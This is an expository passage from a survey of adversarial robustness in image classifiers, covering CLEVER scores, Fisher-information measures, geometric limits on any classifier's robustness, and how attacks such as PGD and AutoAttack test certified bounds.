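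The one-feature margin 1 − t − 2t² has a steepest slope of 5 between t = −1 and t = 1. In a batch of 100 random points, the steepest slope averages about 4.92. A good fit corrects this underestimate by using the spacing of the batch maxima, which cluster just below 5, to estimate the upper limit at about 5. Dividing the margin at t = 0, which is 1, by 5 gives 0.2, the same as the proved radius from the first section. In an image with thousands of input values, the steepest region may occupy a far smaller share of the ball, and random points may never come near it.

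For each network tested, the batch maxima for nearly all the images were statistically consistent with a reverse Weibull distribution. This supports using that distribution, but a good fit to the observed maxima doesn't guarantee that the fitted upper endpoint is correct.

### CLEVER scores and attacks

Weng and colleagues compared the scores with attacks on eleven networks, including three large ImageNet classifiers that no verifier could handle at the time. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class, and an iterated attack designed for ℓ∞ perturbations. For each image, they targeted the least likely class, a random class and the second most likely class.

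If CLEVER scores were true lower bounds, no attack could succeed at a distance smaller than the score. The table shows how often the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded at such a distance on 100 ImageNet images. All distances are in ℓ2, and the mean distances are for random targets.

| Network | Mean attack distance | Mean CLEVER score | Score above attack distance, least likely target | Random target | Runner-up target |
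|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 25% | 23% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 4% | 2% | 0% |

In each of these cases the score is definitely wrong as a lower bound, and the score's true error rate may be higher because the attack may have missed smaller perturbations. Weng and colleagues point out that the excess was fairly small on Inception-v3. They also point out that the score stayed below the attack distance on more than 96% of images for ResNet-50 and MobileNet, though the lowest tabulated figure is exactly 96%.

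The estimates were worse for some of the smaller networks, where the mean score exceeded the mean attack distance. On a simple CIFAR-10 network with the runner-up class as target, the mean score was 0.599 and the mean attack distance was 0.262. The same happened on a defended network for handwritten digits, with all three kinds of target.

The ImageNet scores never exceeded an attack distance in ℓ∞, but that test was much less demanding because an estimate could be several times too high and still pass. The mean scores were about 0.002, and the better attack needed a distance of about 0.012.

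CLEVER may still be useful for comparing networks even if individual scores are wrong. On CIFAR-10, defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own output probabilities, raised the mean score from 0.072 to 0.130 and the mean attack distance from 0.195 to 0.285. Capping the ReLU outputs lowered both. On handwritten digits, however, the same cap raised the score from 0.721 to 0.833 while the attack distance fell from 1.500 to 1.337. Critics also argue that gradient masking can inflate the score. A later section covers this objection and the reply to it.

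### Fisher information

Gradient norms treat the scores as plain numbers. Another measure of vulnerability is how fast a perturbation can change the probabilities that the classifier assigns to its classes. In *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018) measured this change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

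The divergence is zero when the perturbation δ is zero, and it can never be negative. It therefore has no slope at that point, and for small δ it grows with the square of the perturbation:

**divergence ≈ ½ δᵀFδ**

The Fisher information matrix F is the sum of p_k·v_k·v_kᵀ over all classes, where p_k is the probability of class k and v_k is the gradient of log p_k with respect to the input. The most harmful perturbation of a given length ε lies along the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue λ, and it changes the probabilities by about λε²/2. A larger λ should therefore mean a more vulnerable input.

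For an ImageNet photograph, F would have more than 20 billion entries. Zhao and colleagues avoid storing it by computing its product with a trial vector directly from the gradients. Repeating the multiplication turns the vector towards the top eigenvector. This took about 48 seconds per photograph, or 3 seconds when they sampled the classes at random instead of using all 1,000.

With two classes, the largest eigenvalue is p(1 − p)g², where p is the probability of the predicted class and g is again the norm of the margin's gradient. The measure depends on both the steepness of the scores and the classifier's confidence. In *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) regard this as its main advantage over plain gradient norms, because a small perturbation can more easily change the answer of an uncertain classifier.

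High confidence can also make λ misleadingly small. For the linear classifier 3x₁ − 4x₂ at (1, 0.5), p is about 0.73 and λ is 0.197 × 25, or about 4.9. Multiplying both weights by ten doesn't move the decision boundary, as in the first section, but it makes the classifier almost certain, so λ falls to about 0.11. By this measure the classifier is more than forty times less vulnerable, even though the first-order distance m/g is the same for both sets of weights.

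### Ranking architectures

Zhang and colleagues used the largest eigenvalue to compare four common image architectures, first in theory and then by measurement. This eigenvalue is at most the square of the network's steepness times a factor that depends on confidence. They bounded the network's steepness by multiplying together bounds for each layer, and concluded that robustness should tend to increase in the order DenseNet121, VGG16, ResNet18 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16.

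This ranking compares upper bounds, and a network with a larger upper bound can still have the smaller true value. The transformer's bound also leaves out the effect of changes in the attention weights, assuming it is small. That effect is why dot-product attention has an unbounded Lipschitz constant.

The measurements used CIFAR-10 networks trained on Carlini–Wagner adversarial examples. The table compares the mean eigenvalue with the share of attacks that succeeded. PGD had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and both attacks ran for 20 steps.

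| Network | Mean largest eigenvalue | Carlini–Wagner success (%) | PGD success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 14.29 | 55.95 |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 39.39 | 96.97 |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 22.97 | 89.19 |
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 54.55 | 94.81 |

VGG16, third in the theoretical ranking, came first on every measure in the table. Ranking the networks by the eigenvalue gives almost the same order as the Carlini–Wagner attack, with only ViT-B-16 and ResNet18 swapped. But with four networks, a random ranking would agree at least this well one time in six. Ranking them by the average inverse of the eigenvalue gives exactly the Carlini–Wagner order, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

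The order is different under PGD, with ViT-B-16 last. Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because the networks had trained against the other attack. But a measure meant to be independent of attacks should also predict how a network fares against an attack it hasn't trained against.

Their comparison of ResNet18 before and after adversarial training raises the same problem. Training against the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced that attack's success rate from 94% to 30% and the mean eigenvalue from 2.38 to 0.82, but PGD still succeeded on 87% of images. The lower eigenvalue reflected the model's resistance to the attack used in training, but not most of its remaining vulnerability.

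The paper reports correlation coefficients of 0.80 to 0.90 between the Fisher measure and a Lipschitz estimate across images, not between the Fisher measure and the success of attacks. Both quantities come from the same network's gradients, so a strong correlation is unsurprising. The paper also reports agreement with "CLEVER", but its version is a gradient norm from 100 sampled points. It does not divide the margin by this norm, so higher values mean greater vulnerability.

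The measure also took longer to compute than a PGD attack on CIFAR-100, about three times as long for ResNet18 and a third longer for ViT-B-16. Zhang and colleagues estimate it from output probabilities alone as well, which would allow outsiders to test a commercial system. For ResNet18, those estimates were more than 200 times smaller than the gradient-based ones on CIFAR-100 and about 1,000 times smaller on medical images. Both methods ranked the two datasets in the same order, but the estimates from probabilities are far too low to use as eigenvalues.

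Comparisons between datasets are even less reliable. ResNet18 had a mean eigenvalue of 5.95 on chest X-rays and 1.11 on ImageNet, which suggests that the X-ray classifier is much more vulnerable, but the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 37% of the X-rays and 95% of the ImageNet photographs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons reflect the data as well as the model.

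## Limits that the geometry of the data sets for every classifier

A certificate or a gradient estimate describes one trained network, so a poor result may only mean that a better network should be trained. Other researchers study how robust any classifier could be on given data. For some kinds of data, they can prove that if a classifier has a given error rate, most inputs lie close to one it misclassifies, whatever its architecture or training. They argue that such limits distinguish the vulnerability that a better defence could remove from the vulnerability that will remain as long as the classifier makes any errors.

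### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

The clearest example comes from a dataset that Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) invented for *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, which is simple enough to analyse mathematically. Its inputs lie on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere an input came from. Most of the experiments use 500 dimensions.

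If a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong, the errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a round cap around one pole. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, which is related to the fact that a circle encloses the most area for a given perimeter.

On a unit sphere in three dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the surface extends only about 11° from its pole, and a random point is on average 79° from the cap. In 500 dimensions, the cap is much wider. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045, in size and is close to normally distributed. A normal variable is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 1% of the time, so the cap begins where the first coordinate reaches 2.33/√500, or about 0.10. A random point has a first coordinate near zero, so its average distance from the cap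 is about 0.10, or 6°.

This effect is called concentration of measure. In a concentrated space, any set that contains a noticeable share of the points is close to almost all the others. For an error rate μ in n dimensions, the average ℓ2 distance to the nearest error is at most about

**Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n**

A distance of 0.10 is short on this sphere. When Gilmer and colleagues sampled 10,000 random points from it, the closest two were 1.25 apart. Reducing the error rate increases the distance only slowly, and doubling the distance to 0.21 would require an error rate of about 1 in 600,000.

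Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, and used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest errors. The distances to these errors were all close to the theoretical maximum for the networks' error rates, so on this dataset the networks could become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

The limit does not apply when the error rate is exactly zero. One of the three designs, a network that squares its hidden values, can represent a perfect classifier, and it learned one when training data were unlimited. When trained on a million examples, it made no errors on 20 million random test points, but most of its 500 learned coefficients were outside the range that a perfect classifier needs, and adversarial examples existed. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also constructs a near-perfect robust classifier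 for the two spheres.

A related theorem in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) doesn't assume that the classifier makes any errors. If a classifier assigns at most half of a sphere to some class, expanding the rest of the sphere by a small distance ε covers almost everything. Up to a constant, the share of that class's inputs with no adversarial example within ε is at most the class's peak density, relative to a uniform spread, times e^(−(n−1)ε²/2). For n = 500 and ε = 0.2, the exponential factor is about 0.00005, so almost every input in the class has an adversarial example within ε unless the peak density is very high.

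### Data from a smooth generator

Image generators can produce realistic photographs from random numbers. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that the data come from such a generator, which turns a latent vector z of d independent standard normal numbers into an image g(z). The generator must be smooth, meaning that a small change in z produces a limited change in the image. In the simplest case, it has a Lipschitz constant L.

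Any classifier of images also divides the latent space into regions, one per class. With two equally common classes, the boundary that keeps latent vectors farthest from the other class is flat and passes through the centre. Even then, about 95% of latent vectors are within 2 of the boundary, because a normal variable falls within two standard deviations of its mean that often. The corresponding images are therefore within 2L of an image that gets a different answer. For any number of classes, as long as the classifier assigns none of them more than half the data, the share of images within a distance η of a changed answer is at least

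**1 − √(π/2)·e^(−(η/L)²/2)**

This simpler formula gives 83% for η = 2L. The length of z is typically about √d. If the images have the same typical length and L = 1, a perturbation of length 2 is a fifth of an image's length for d = 100 and a fiftieth for d = 10,000.

Fawzi and colleagues prove three further results:

- The first theorem concerns changes that lead to another image the generator could produce. An unrestricted attacker can do at least as well, but any classifier can be modified so that unrestricted changes must be at least half as long as the restricted ones were. The modified classifier replaces each input with the nearest image that the generator can produce and classifies that image instead.
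- Two classifiers that disagree on at most a share δ of the data have common adversarial perturbations for almost as many images as the first theorem gives, with 2δ subtracted. This requires that no class, after adding δ to its share, exceeds half the data.
- The generator need not match the real data exactly. If moving the generated images by an average distance δ can turn their distribution into the real one, the limit on the average adversarial distance increases by only δ. For an exact generator, that limit is about 0.80L with two equally common classes and 0.47L with ten.

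Fawzi and colleagues trained generators with d = 100 on house-number photographs (SVHN) and CIFAR-10. The table gives 25th-percentile distances as fractions of the typical image length. The limit means that at least a quarter of images have an adversarial perturbation no longer than the given fraction.

| Dataset | Network | Limit for any classifier | Measured, generated images only | Measured, any change |
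|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | LeNet | 0.36 | 0.033 | 0.0039 |
| SVHN | ResNet-101 | 0.36 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 0.10 | 0.0048 | 0.00023 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 0.10 | 0.0059 | 0.00020 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.10 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

The adversarially trained network is about ten times more robust than the ordinary one, but its measured distance is still 50 times smaller than the limit. The limit therefore explains little of these networks' vulnerability. It may also be too high, since Fawzi and colleagues consider their estimate of the generator's smoothness conservative. They also conclude that if human vision withstands small perturbations, a very smooth generator with a very large latent space cannot be a correct model of natural images.

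### How spread out real images are

Gilmer and colleagues also doubted that their result for spheres applies to real images, because handwritten digits vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others. If a classifier erred only in the region containing the most extreme 1% of MNIST digits along the direction of greatest variation, its errors would lie at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the digits. A convolutional network with a similar error rate, 0.7%, had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore allows a classifier whose errors are much farther away than the network's.

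*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a general measurement. An error region is expanded by adding every input within ε of it. The concentration function is the smallest share of the data that an expanded region can contain if the original region contained at least a share α. No classifier with an error rate of α or more can have an error rate under attack below this value. For example, if every region containing at least 5% of the data expanded to contain at least 60%, a classifier with a 5% error rate would have a robust accuracy of at most 40%.

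Nobody can search all possible error regions, so Mahloujifar and colleagues searched a restricted family. For ℓ∞, they enclosed dense clusters of training images in boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. Expanding that region by ε shrinks every box by ε on each side. They then counted how many held-out test images lay in the region before and after the expansion.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the researchers found a region that covered 14.22% of the images and grew to 29.21% when expanded by the budget. An adversarially trained network by Aleksander Madry and colleagues had a similar ordinary error rate of 12.70%, but attacks raised it to 52.96%. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the expanded region covered 8.28% of the images and the network's error rate under attack was 10.70%, which suggested that the network was almost as robust as the data allowed.

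Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, showed that the estimates of concentration made with boxes were much too high. They instead used half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat boundary. Expanding a half-space by ε only shifts its boundary, and the dual norm from the linear case gives the exact shift. Their program searches for directions in which the data vary a lot and this shift is small.

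They first tested both methods on normally distributed data with 784 dimensions, where the right answer is known from theory. A region containing 5% of the probability must grow to at least 25.95% when ε equals one standard deviation. The region found with half-spaces grew to 26.37%, and the one found with boxes grew to 89.75%. The next table compares the two methods on images, with all perturbation budgets measured in ℓ∞.

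| Dataset and budget | Minimum size of error region (%) | Size after expansion, boxes (%) | Size after expansion, half-spaces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1 | 7.24 | 1.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.3 | 5 | 17.46 | 8.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5 | 8.13 | 5.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5 | 18.13 | 6.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5 | 28.83 | 7.34 |

By this measure, concentration alone would not prevent a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 5% ordinary errors from reaching a robust accuracy of more than 93% at a perturbation size of 8/255. The apparent limit on MNIST also largely disappears. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on these datasets.

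These measurements can only show that the data permit robustness. Finding a region that grows little proves that the limit is no stricter than that growth, but failing to find one could just mean that the search was poor, as it was with the boxes. Mahloujifar and colleagues also point out that finding such a region doesn't provide a classifier. The classifier would have to give the true answer everywhere outside the region, and learning to do that may be very hard or even infeasible.

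The measurement also ignores the labels, an objection that *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) develops. The best half-space may contain images that are extreme in one direction but easy to classify. Real classifiers tend to make mistakes on ambiguous images, which may be much closer to the rest of the data. The 93% figure is therefore probably too optimistic a target for a classifier with realistic errors.

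### Pairing images from different classes

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derive a limit that uses the labels. If a cat image and a dog image are at most 2ε apart, an attacker with budget ε can change both into the image halfway between them. The classifier assigns that image only one label, so it must misclassify at least one of the two altered images.

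Suppose a dataset has 100 cats and 100 dogs, and 10 cats can each be paired with a different dog within 2ε. Every classifier then misclassifies at least 10 of the 200 images, or 5%, under attack. Finding the largest number of such pairs is an optimal-transport problem, which minimizes the total penalty for moving one distribution onto another. Here the penalty is 0 for a pair of images within 2ε and 1 for any other pair. The solution gives exactly the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve under attack.

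For two equally common, normally distributed classes with the same spread in every direction, a linear classifier achieves this optimum. If the centres are 4 standard deviations apart, the lowest possible error rate is 2.3% without an attack. It rises to 15.9% at an ℓ2 budget of one standard deviation, and to 50% at two, because the attacker can then make the classes indistinguishable. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the method to more than two classes and other measures of error, and gives a weaker bound that takes less computation.

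Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared the optimum with the performance of networks trained for robustness. According to Prescott and colleagues, however, the resulting lower bound on error is close to zero for ℓ∞ attacks, so it excludes almost no error rates for those attacks.

A finite sample can hide the overlap between classes, so a bound near zero isn't evidence that a robust classifier exists. If two classes have exactly the same normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, no classifier can do better than guessing, but two random points are typically about 78 standard deviations apart. At a perturbation budget of one standard deviation, no points from different classes would be close enough to pair, so the calculation on the sample would give a minimum error of zero instead of 50%.

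Where classes overlap, attacks can also cause unavoidable extra error even when the exact distribution is known. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) consider data in which the more likely class alternates over short distances. A classifier can either ignore a short stretch and misclassify most inputs in it, or follow the change and leave nearby inputs within the attacker's reach. They calculate how fast the extra error grows with the attack budget ε in the worst case. The rate depends on how smoothly the class probabilities vary and how often they are close to one half. For some settings the error grows in proportion to ε^0.75, which for small budgets is much faster than growth in proportion to ε. The result assumes that data occur throughout the input space with a density that is never close to zero, which is unlikely for photographs.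 Because its constants are unspecified, it gives no figure for a particular dataset.

### Data packed into small regions

The sphere and generator theorems assume that the data are spread out. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) show in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that robustness instead requires the data to be "concentrated", meaning that nearly all of them lie in a tiny part of the input space. This differs from concentration of measure, where every sizeable set is near almost all the data.

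Their first theorem assumes that inputs are scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1 and that a classifier's error rate under ℓ2 attacks of size ε is at most δ. At least one class must then have a share 1 − δ of its inputs in a region whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−nε), where n is the number of input dimensions. This is because a class's robust inputs lie more than ε inside the region the classifier assigns to it, and in many dimensions that interior has very little volume. Reducing a ball's radius by 10% removes 27% of its volume in three dimensions, but in 500 dimensions it leaves less than one part in 10²² of the volume.

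The second theorem also requires the classes to be separated, because classes that each occupy a small volume could still occupy the same region. Each class must have a share 1 − δ of its inputs in its own region, and at most a share γ of its inputs within 2ε of the other classes' regions. There is then a classifier whose error rate under attack is at most δ + γ.

Pal and colleagues also construct data on a sphere for which the theorem in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* gives no useful limit. Points in one class have distances from a point P that are uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary separates the two classes perfectly. An attacker who can move each point by up to 0.01 can push only a tenth of the first class across the boundary and, in high dimensions, almost none of the second, so the error rate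 under attack is about 5%. The theorem still holds, but it rules nothing out because the first class has no finite peak density.

Pal and colleagues suggest that natural images are concentrated, as they define the term, because people recognize them robustly. The first theorem supports this only partly. A classifier that always answers "dog" is robust on data with 95% dogs, but we can infer almost nothing from its existence about how the images are distributed. The second theorem doesn't provide a general way to find the regions or to train the classifier.

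### Limits for particular kinds of network

The network can also set a limit, as Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove for convolutional networks with random weights in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. A single step along the gradient changes the network's answer with probability at least 0.95. If most of the input's d numbers are not close to zero, the step's ℓ2 length is on the order of the input's ℓ2 length divided by √d. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 1.8% of the image's ℓ2 length, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

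The proof combines three facts that hold with high probability. The score at the input has absolute value at most a constant a, its gradient there has length at least C, and within a distance of 2a/C the gradient changes by at most C/3. Following the gradient over that distance therefore changes the score by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is enough to change its sign. A more technical argument shows that a single straight step also changes the sign.

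The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, widths that don't grow much from layer to layer, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. Most importantly, it assumes random weights, so it shows that small adversarial perturbations exist before training but leaves open whether training can remove them.

Other bounds concern attackers who can change the input in only a few directions. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, defines the fooling rate of a set of directions as the share of one class's test inputs that some ℓ2 perturbation of size ε along those directions can move into the other class. A perturbation that uses the same single direction for all inputs is called a universal adversarial perturbation.

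For the linear score 3x₁ − 4x₂ at (1, 0.5), an attacker who can change only x₁ lowers the score by 3 per unit of change instead of 5, so the ℓ2 distance to the boundary rises from 0.2 to 1/3. When the input has 3,072 dimensions, restricting the attacker to 30 random directions makes the necessary perturbation about ten times longer. The perturbation can be much shorter if the directions line up with the gradient.

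Dohmatob and colleagues prove lower bounds on the fooling rate, the share of inputs that the best possible attack can fool, and test them on real networks. Suppose the bound for a network is 40%. An attack along the permitted directions that fools 45% of inputs confirms the bound for the network and inputs tested. An attack that fools 30% is inconclusive, because a better one might fool more. Certifying more than 60% of the inputs against all such perturbations would refute the bound.

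### What would refute a limit

A limit for every classifier is harder to confirm because attacks can only test classifiers that exist. Attacks that succeed within the limit are consistent with it, but bad training could also explain their success. The distances measured for Fawzi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks were 50 to 500 times smaller than the limit, which fits either explanation.

A single classifier certified beyond the limit would refute it, if the data meet the theorem's assumptions. On the two spheres, the classifier would have to misclassify at least 1% of the inner sphere and still have an average certified radius above 0.10, counting misclassified points as zero, by more than the sampling error and the small error in the normal approximation. The outer sphere is 0.3 away, so the distance between the classes does not rule out such a result. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust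 classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) derives a guarantee for this dataset that falls short of the optimum, as the theorem requires.

Some of Gilmer and colleagues' networks appeared slightly more robust than the theorem allows. This doesn't refute the limit, because Gilmer and colleagues used attacks to estimate the distance to the closest error, and an attack can miss that error and overestimate the distance. They attribute the excess to noise in the measurements, including such misses.

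A certificate for real images that exceeded Fawzi and colleagues' limit would show that the assumptions about the data are wrong, probably because the generator is a poor model of photographs or its estimated smoothness is wrong. A CIFAR-10 image with typical pixel values of 0.5 has a length of about 28, so their limit of 0.10 corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 2.8. To contradict the limit, a classifier that doesn't assign most images to one class would need certificates at that radius for clearly more than 75% of images. Salman and colleagues' best smoothed classifier certified 25% of images at a radius of 1.75, so existing certificates are far too weak to test the limit.

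## Attack success as the measure, and how it tests a bound across budgets

A successful attack shows only that one changed input gets a different answer, while a certificate covers every perturbation within a radius and the limits in the previous section cover every classifier. Researchers who trust attacks first value this result because it holds for the classifier as deployed, with its actual software, rounding and preprocessing, and depends on no assumptions about the data.

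Attacks also work on networks for which nobody can compute a useful certificate. One is ViT-B/16, the standard base-size vision transformer, which is far larger than the simplified ones in the verification competition. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, attacked it on ImageNet with an ℓ1 budget of 20, which allows an average change of about 0.03 brightness levels per input number on a 224 by 224 pixel image. The most successful of their three attacks changed the answer for 76% of the images that the network had classified correctly, so the network's robust accuracy on those images is at most 24%.

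A failed attack is much harder to interpret, because the reason may be a robust classifier or a poor search.

### How the attacks search

Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for an adversarial example within a fixed budget ε. Xu and Sivaranjani used a typical ℓ2 version on handwritten digits. The attack starts from a small random perturbation and takes 40 steps, each of length ε/10 in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If a step makes the perturbation longer than ε, the attack shrinks it back to length ε. It then clips every pixel to the valid range from 0 to 1. The steps total 4ε in length, so the search can cross the permitted ball and still change direction.

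PGD can fail on a very confident network. With two classes and a margin of 20, the wrong class has a probability of about two billionths, and the gradient of the usual loss shrinks in proportion to that probability. Rounding errors can then be much larger than the gradient.

Minimum-distance attacks look for the shortest successful perturbation instead of working within a fixed budget. DeepFool repeatedly applies the linear formula from the first section until the classifier's answer changes. For the margin 1 − t − 2t², the slope at t = 0 predicts a boundary at t = 1. The margin there is −2, so the attack stops at a distance of 1, twice the true minimum. Bisection between the original and the changed input then reduces the distance to 0.5.

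The Carlini–Wagner attack minimizes the squared length of the perturbation plus a constant c times the remaining margin. If c is too small, the perturbation doesn't change the classifier's answer, and if c is too large, the perturbation is longer than necessary, so the program searches for a value in between. FMN, one of the attacks that Shirian and colleagues used, reduces the budget whenever the current perturbation succeeds and increases it whenever the perturbation fails.

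Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to make evaluations less dependent on each researcher's choice of settings. It combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the ordinary loss;
- the same method aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss that divides the true class's lead over the target class by the gap between the highest score and the average of the third- and fourth-highest, so that multiplying all the scores by ten has no effect;
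- a minimum-distance attack called FAB;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients but changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help.

An input counts as surviving only if all four of AutoAttack's attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

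### Defences that hid their gradients

Gradient masking, which critics also raise against CLEVER, occurs when a model has adversarial examples but its gradients don't help find them. Suppose a classifier with one input x rounds it to the nearest tenth and then computes the score 1.1 − 2x. At x = 0.2 the score is 0.7, and the answer changes once x passes 0.55. But rounding makes the score flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and PGD never moves the input. The classifier appears to survive every such attack, although a change of just over 0.35 would fool it.

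In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences without proofs from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that were hard for an attacker to use. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially, using three techniques:

- For rounding and similar steps, they ran the step as usual but replaced it with a smooth function when computing the gradient. In the example above, ignoring the rounding gives a slope of −2, which leads PGD straight past 0.55.
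- For defences that alter the input at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.
- For defences that run a long optimization before classifying the input, they changed variables so that the attack searched directly over the results of that optimization.

No standard set of attacks suits every defence, so evaluators also expect an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence. Researchers who try to write one for their own defence often still miss its weaknesses. Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed this in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) by breaking thirteen published defences, most of which had already faced adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues report the same problem for defences of language models. They bypassed twelve, with success rates above 90% for most, although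 most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. They argue that an evaluation should assume an attacker who knows the defence, adapts to it and uses considerable resources to search for a successful attack.

The evaluation by Dhar and colleagues is an example of how image classifiers are tested in 2026. They ran PGD with two losses and five random restarts, and also ran AutoAttack. In further tests they varied the ℓ∞ budget from 0.01 to 0.08 and the number of steps from 10 to 100.

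### Testing a bound step by step

An attack can refute a certified radius only if it targets exactly what the certificate covers. A sound comparison proceeds as follows:

1. **Fix the classifier.** The attack and the certificate must use the same weights, preprocessing and decision rule. If the certificate is for a vote over noisy copies, the attack has to change the vote.
2. **Fix the norm and the input scale.** Many image classifiers divide pixel values by a standard deviation of about 0.25 before the first layer. A radius of 0.5 measured after this step is only about 0.125 on the original scale from 0 to 1.
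3. **Fix the inputs and the total.** Both accuracies should be shares of the same full test set, and inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack should count as failures in both.
4. **Run every attack on every input.** For each input, save the shortest perturbation that changes the answer. Then reload the changed input, run the classifier again and measure the perturbation's length directly, because the nominal budget may be larger than the perturbation.
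5. **Plot both accuracies against ε.** Certified accuracy must never exceed accuracy under attack.
6. **Compare input by input.** If the shortest successful perturbation lies within an input's certified radius, it refutes a deterministic certificate. For a probabilistic one, the tester has to count violations, as the section on smoothing explained.

Step 4 combines the attacks separately for each input, because different attacks succeed on different inputs. Suppose that, out of four inputs, one attack breaks A and B and another breaks B and C. Each attack has a success rate of 50%, but together they break 75% of the inputs.

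The final comparison can also include misclassified inputs, because an attack can test their certificates too.

### Why the curves are not enough

Suppose a classifier gets four inputs right and a program certifies a radius for each. The table compares each input's radius with its shortest successful perturbation.

| Input | Certified radius | Shortest successful perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
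| 2 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The third certificate is false, because a perturbation of 0.28 changes an answer certified as safe up to 0.30. The two accuracy curves don't show this error.

| ε | Certified accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.20 | 75 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 75 |
| 0.30 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.40 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 25 |

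The curves meet at some budgets but never cross. At ε = 0.30, inputs 3 and 4 have certificates and inputs 2 and 4 survive the attacks, so both shares are 50%. The equal shares don't show that an attack succeeded on input 3 despite its certificate, because input 2 survives without one.

The curves show only whether the sorted list of radii stays below the sorted list of attack distances. Here the sorted radii are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, and the sorted distances are 0.25, 0.28, 0.35 and 0.90, so every radius is below the distance in the same position. If the curves cross, at least one certificate must be false, but false certificates may still exist when the curves don't cross, and there can be many of them if the gap between the curves is large.

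### Signs that an attack failed

A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so the success rate of an ideal attack cannot fall as ε grows. If measured success falls, or stays flat well below 100%, the attack is probably missing adversarial examples.

Success should also reach 100% when the budget is unlimited. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 1 lets the attacker replace the image with any other, so some perturbation succeeds unless the classifier gives the same answer to everything. A budget of 0.5 is already enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image only one answer, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy at this budget is at most 10%. If the measured accuracy under attack is higher, the attack has missed perturbations that would have succeeded.

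Athalye and colleagues list further warning signs: a single gradient step works better than many, an attack without access to the gradients beats one with access, or random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.

Experiments by Shirian and colleagues show an attack missing adversarial examples within its budget. The researchers kept the ℓ1 budget of 20 but also capped the change to each input number at 4/255. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the cap cannot make an ideal attack more successful. But on ViT-B/16, adding the cap raised an adaptive PGD attack's success rate from 63.50% to 67.25%. The uncapped attack must therefore have missed adversarial examples for at least 3.75% of the images. It missed many more, since FMN succeeded on 76% under the same ℓ1 budget.

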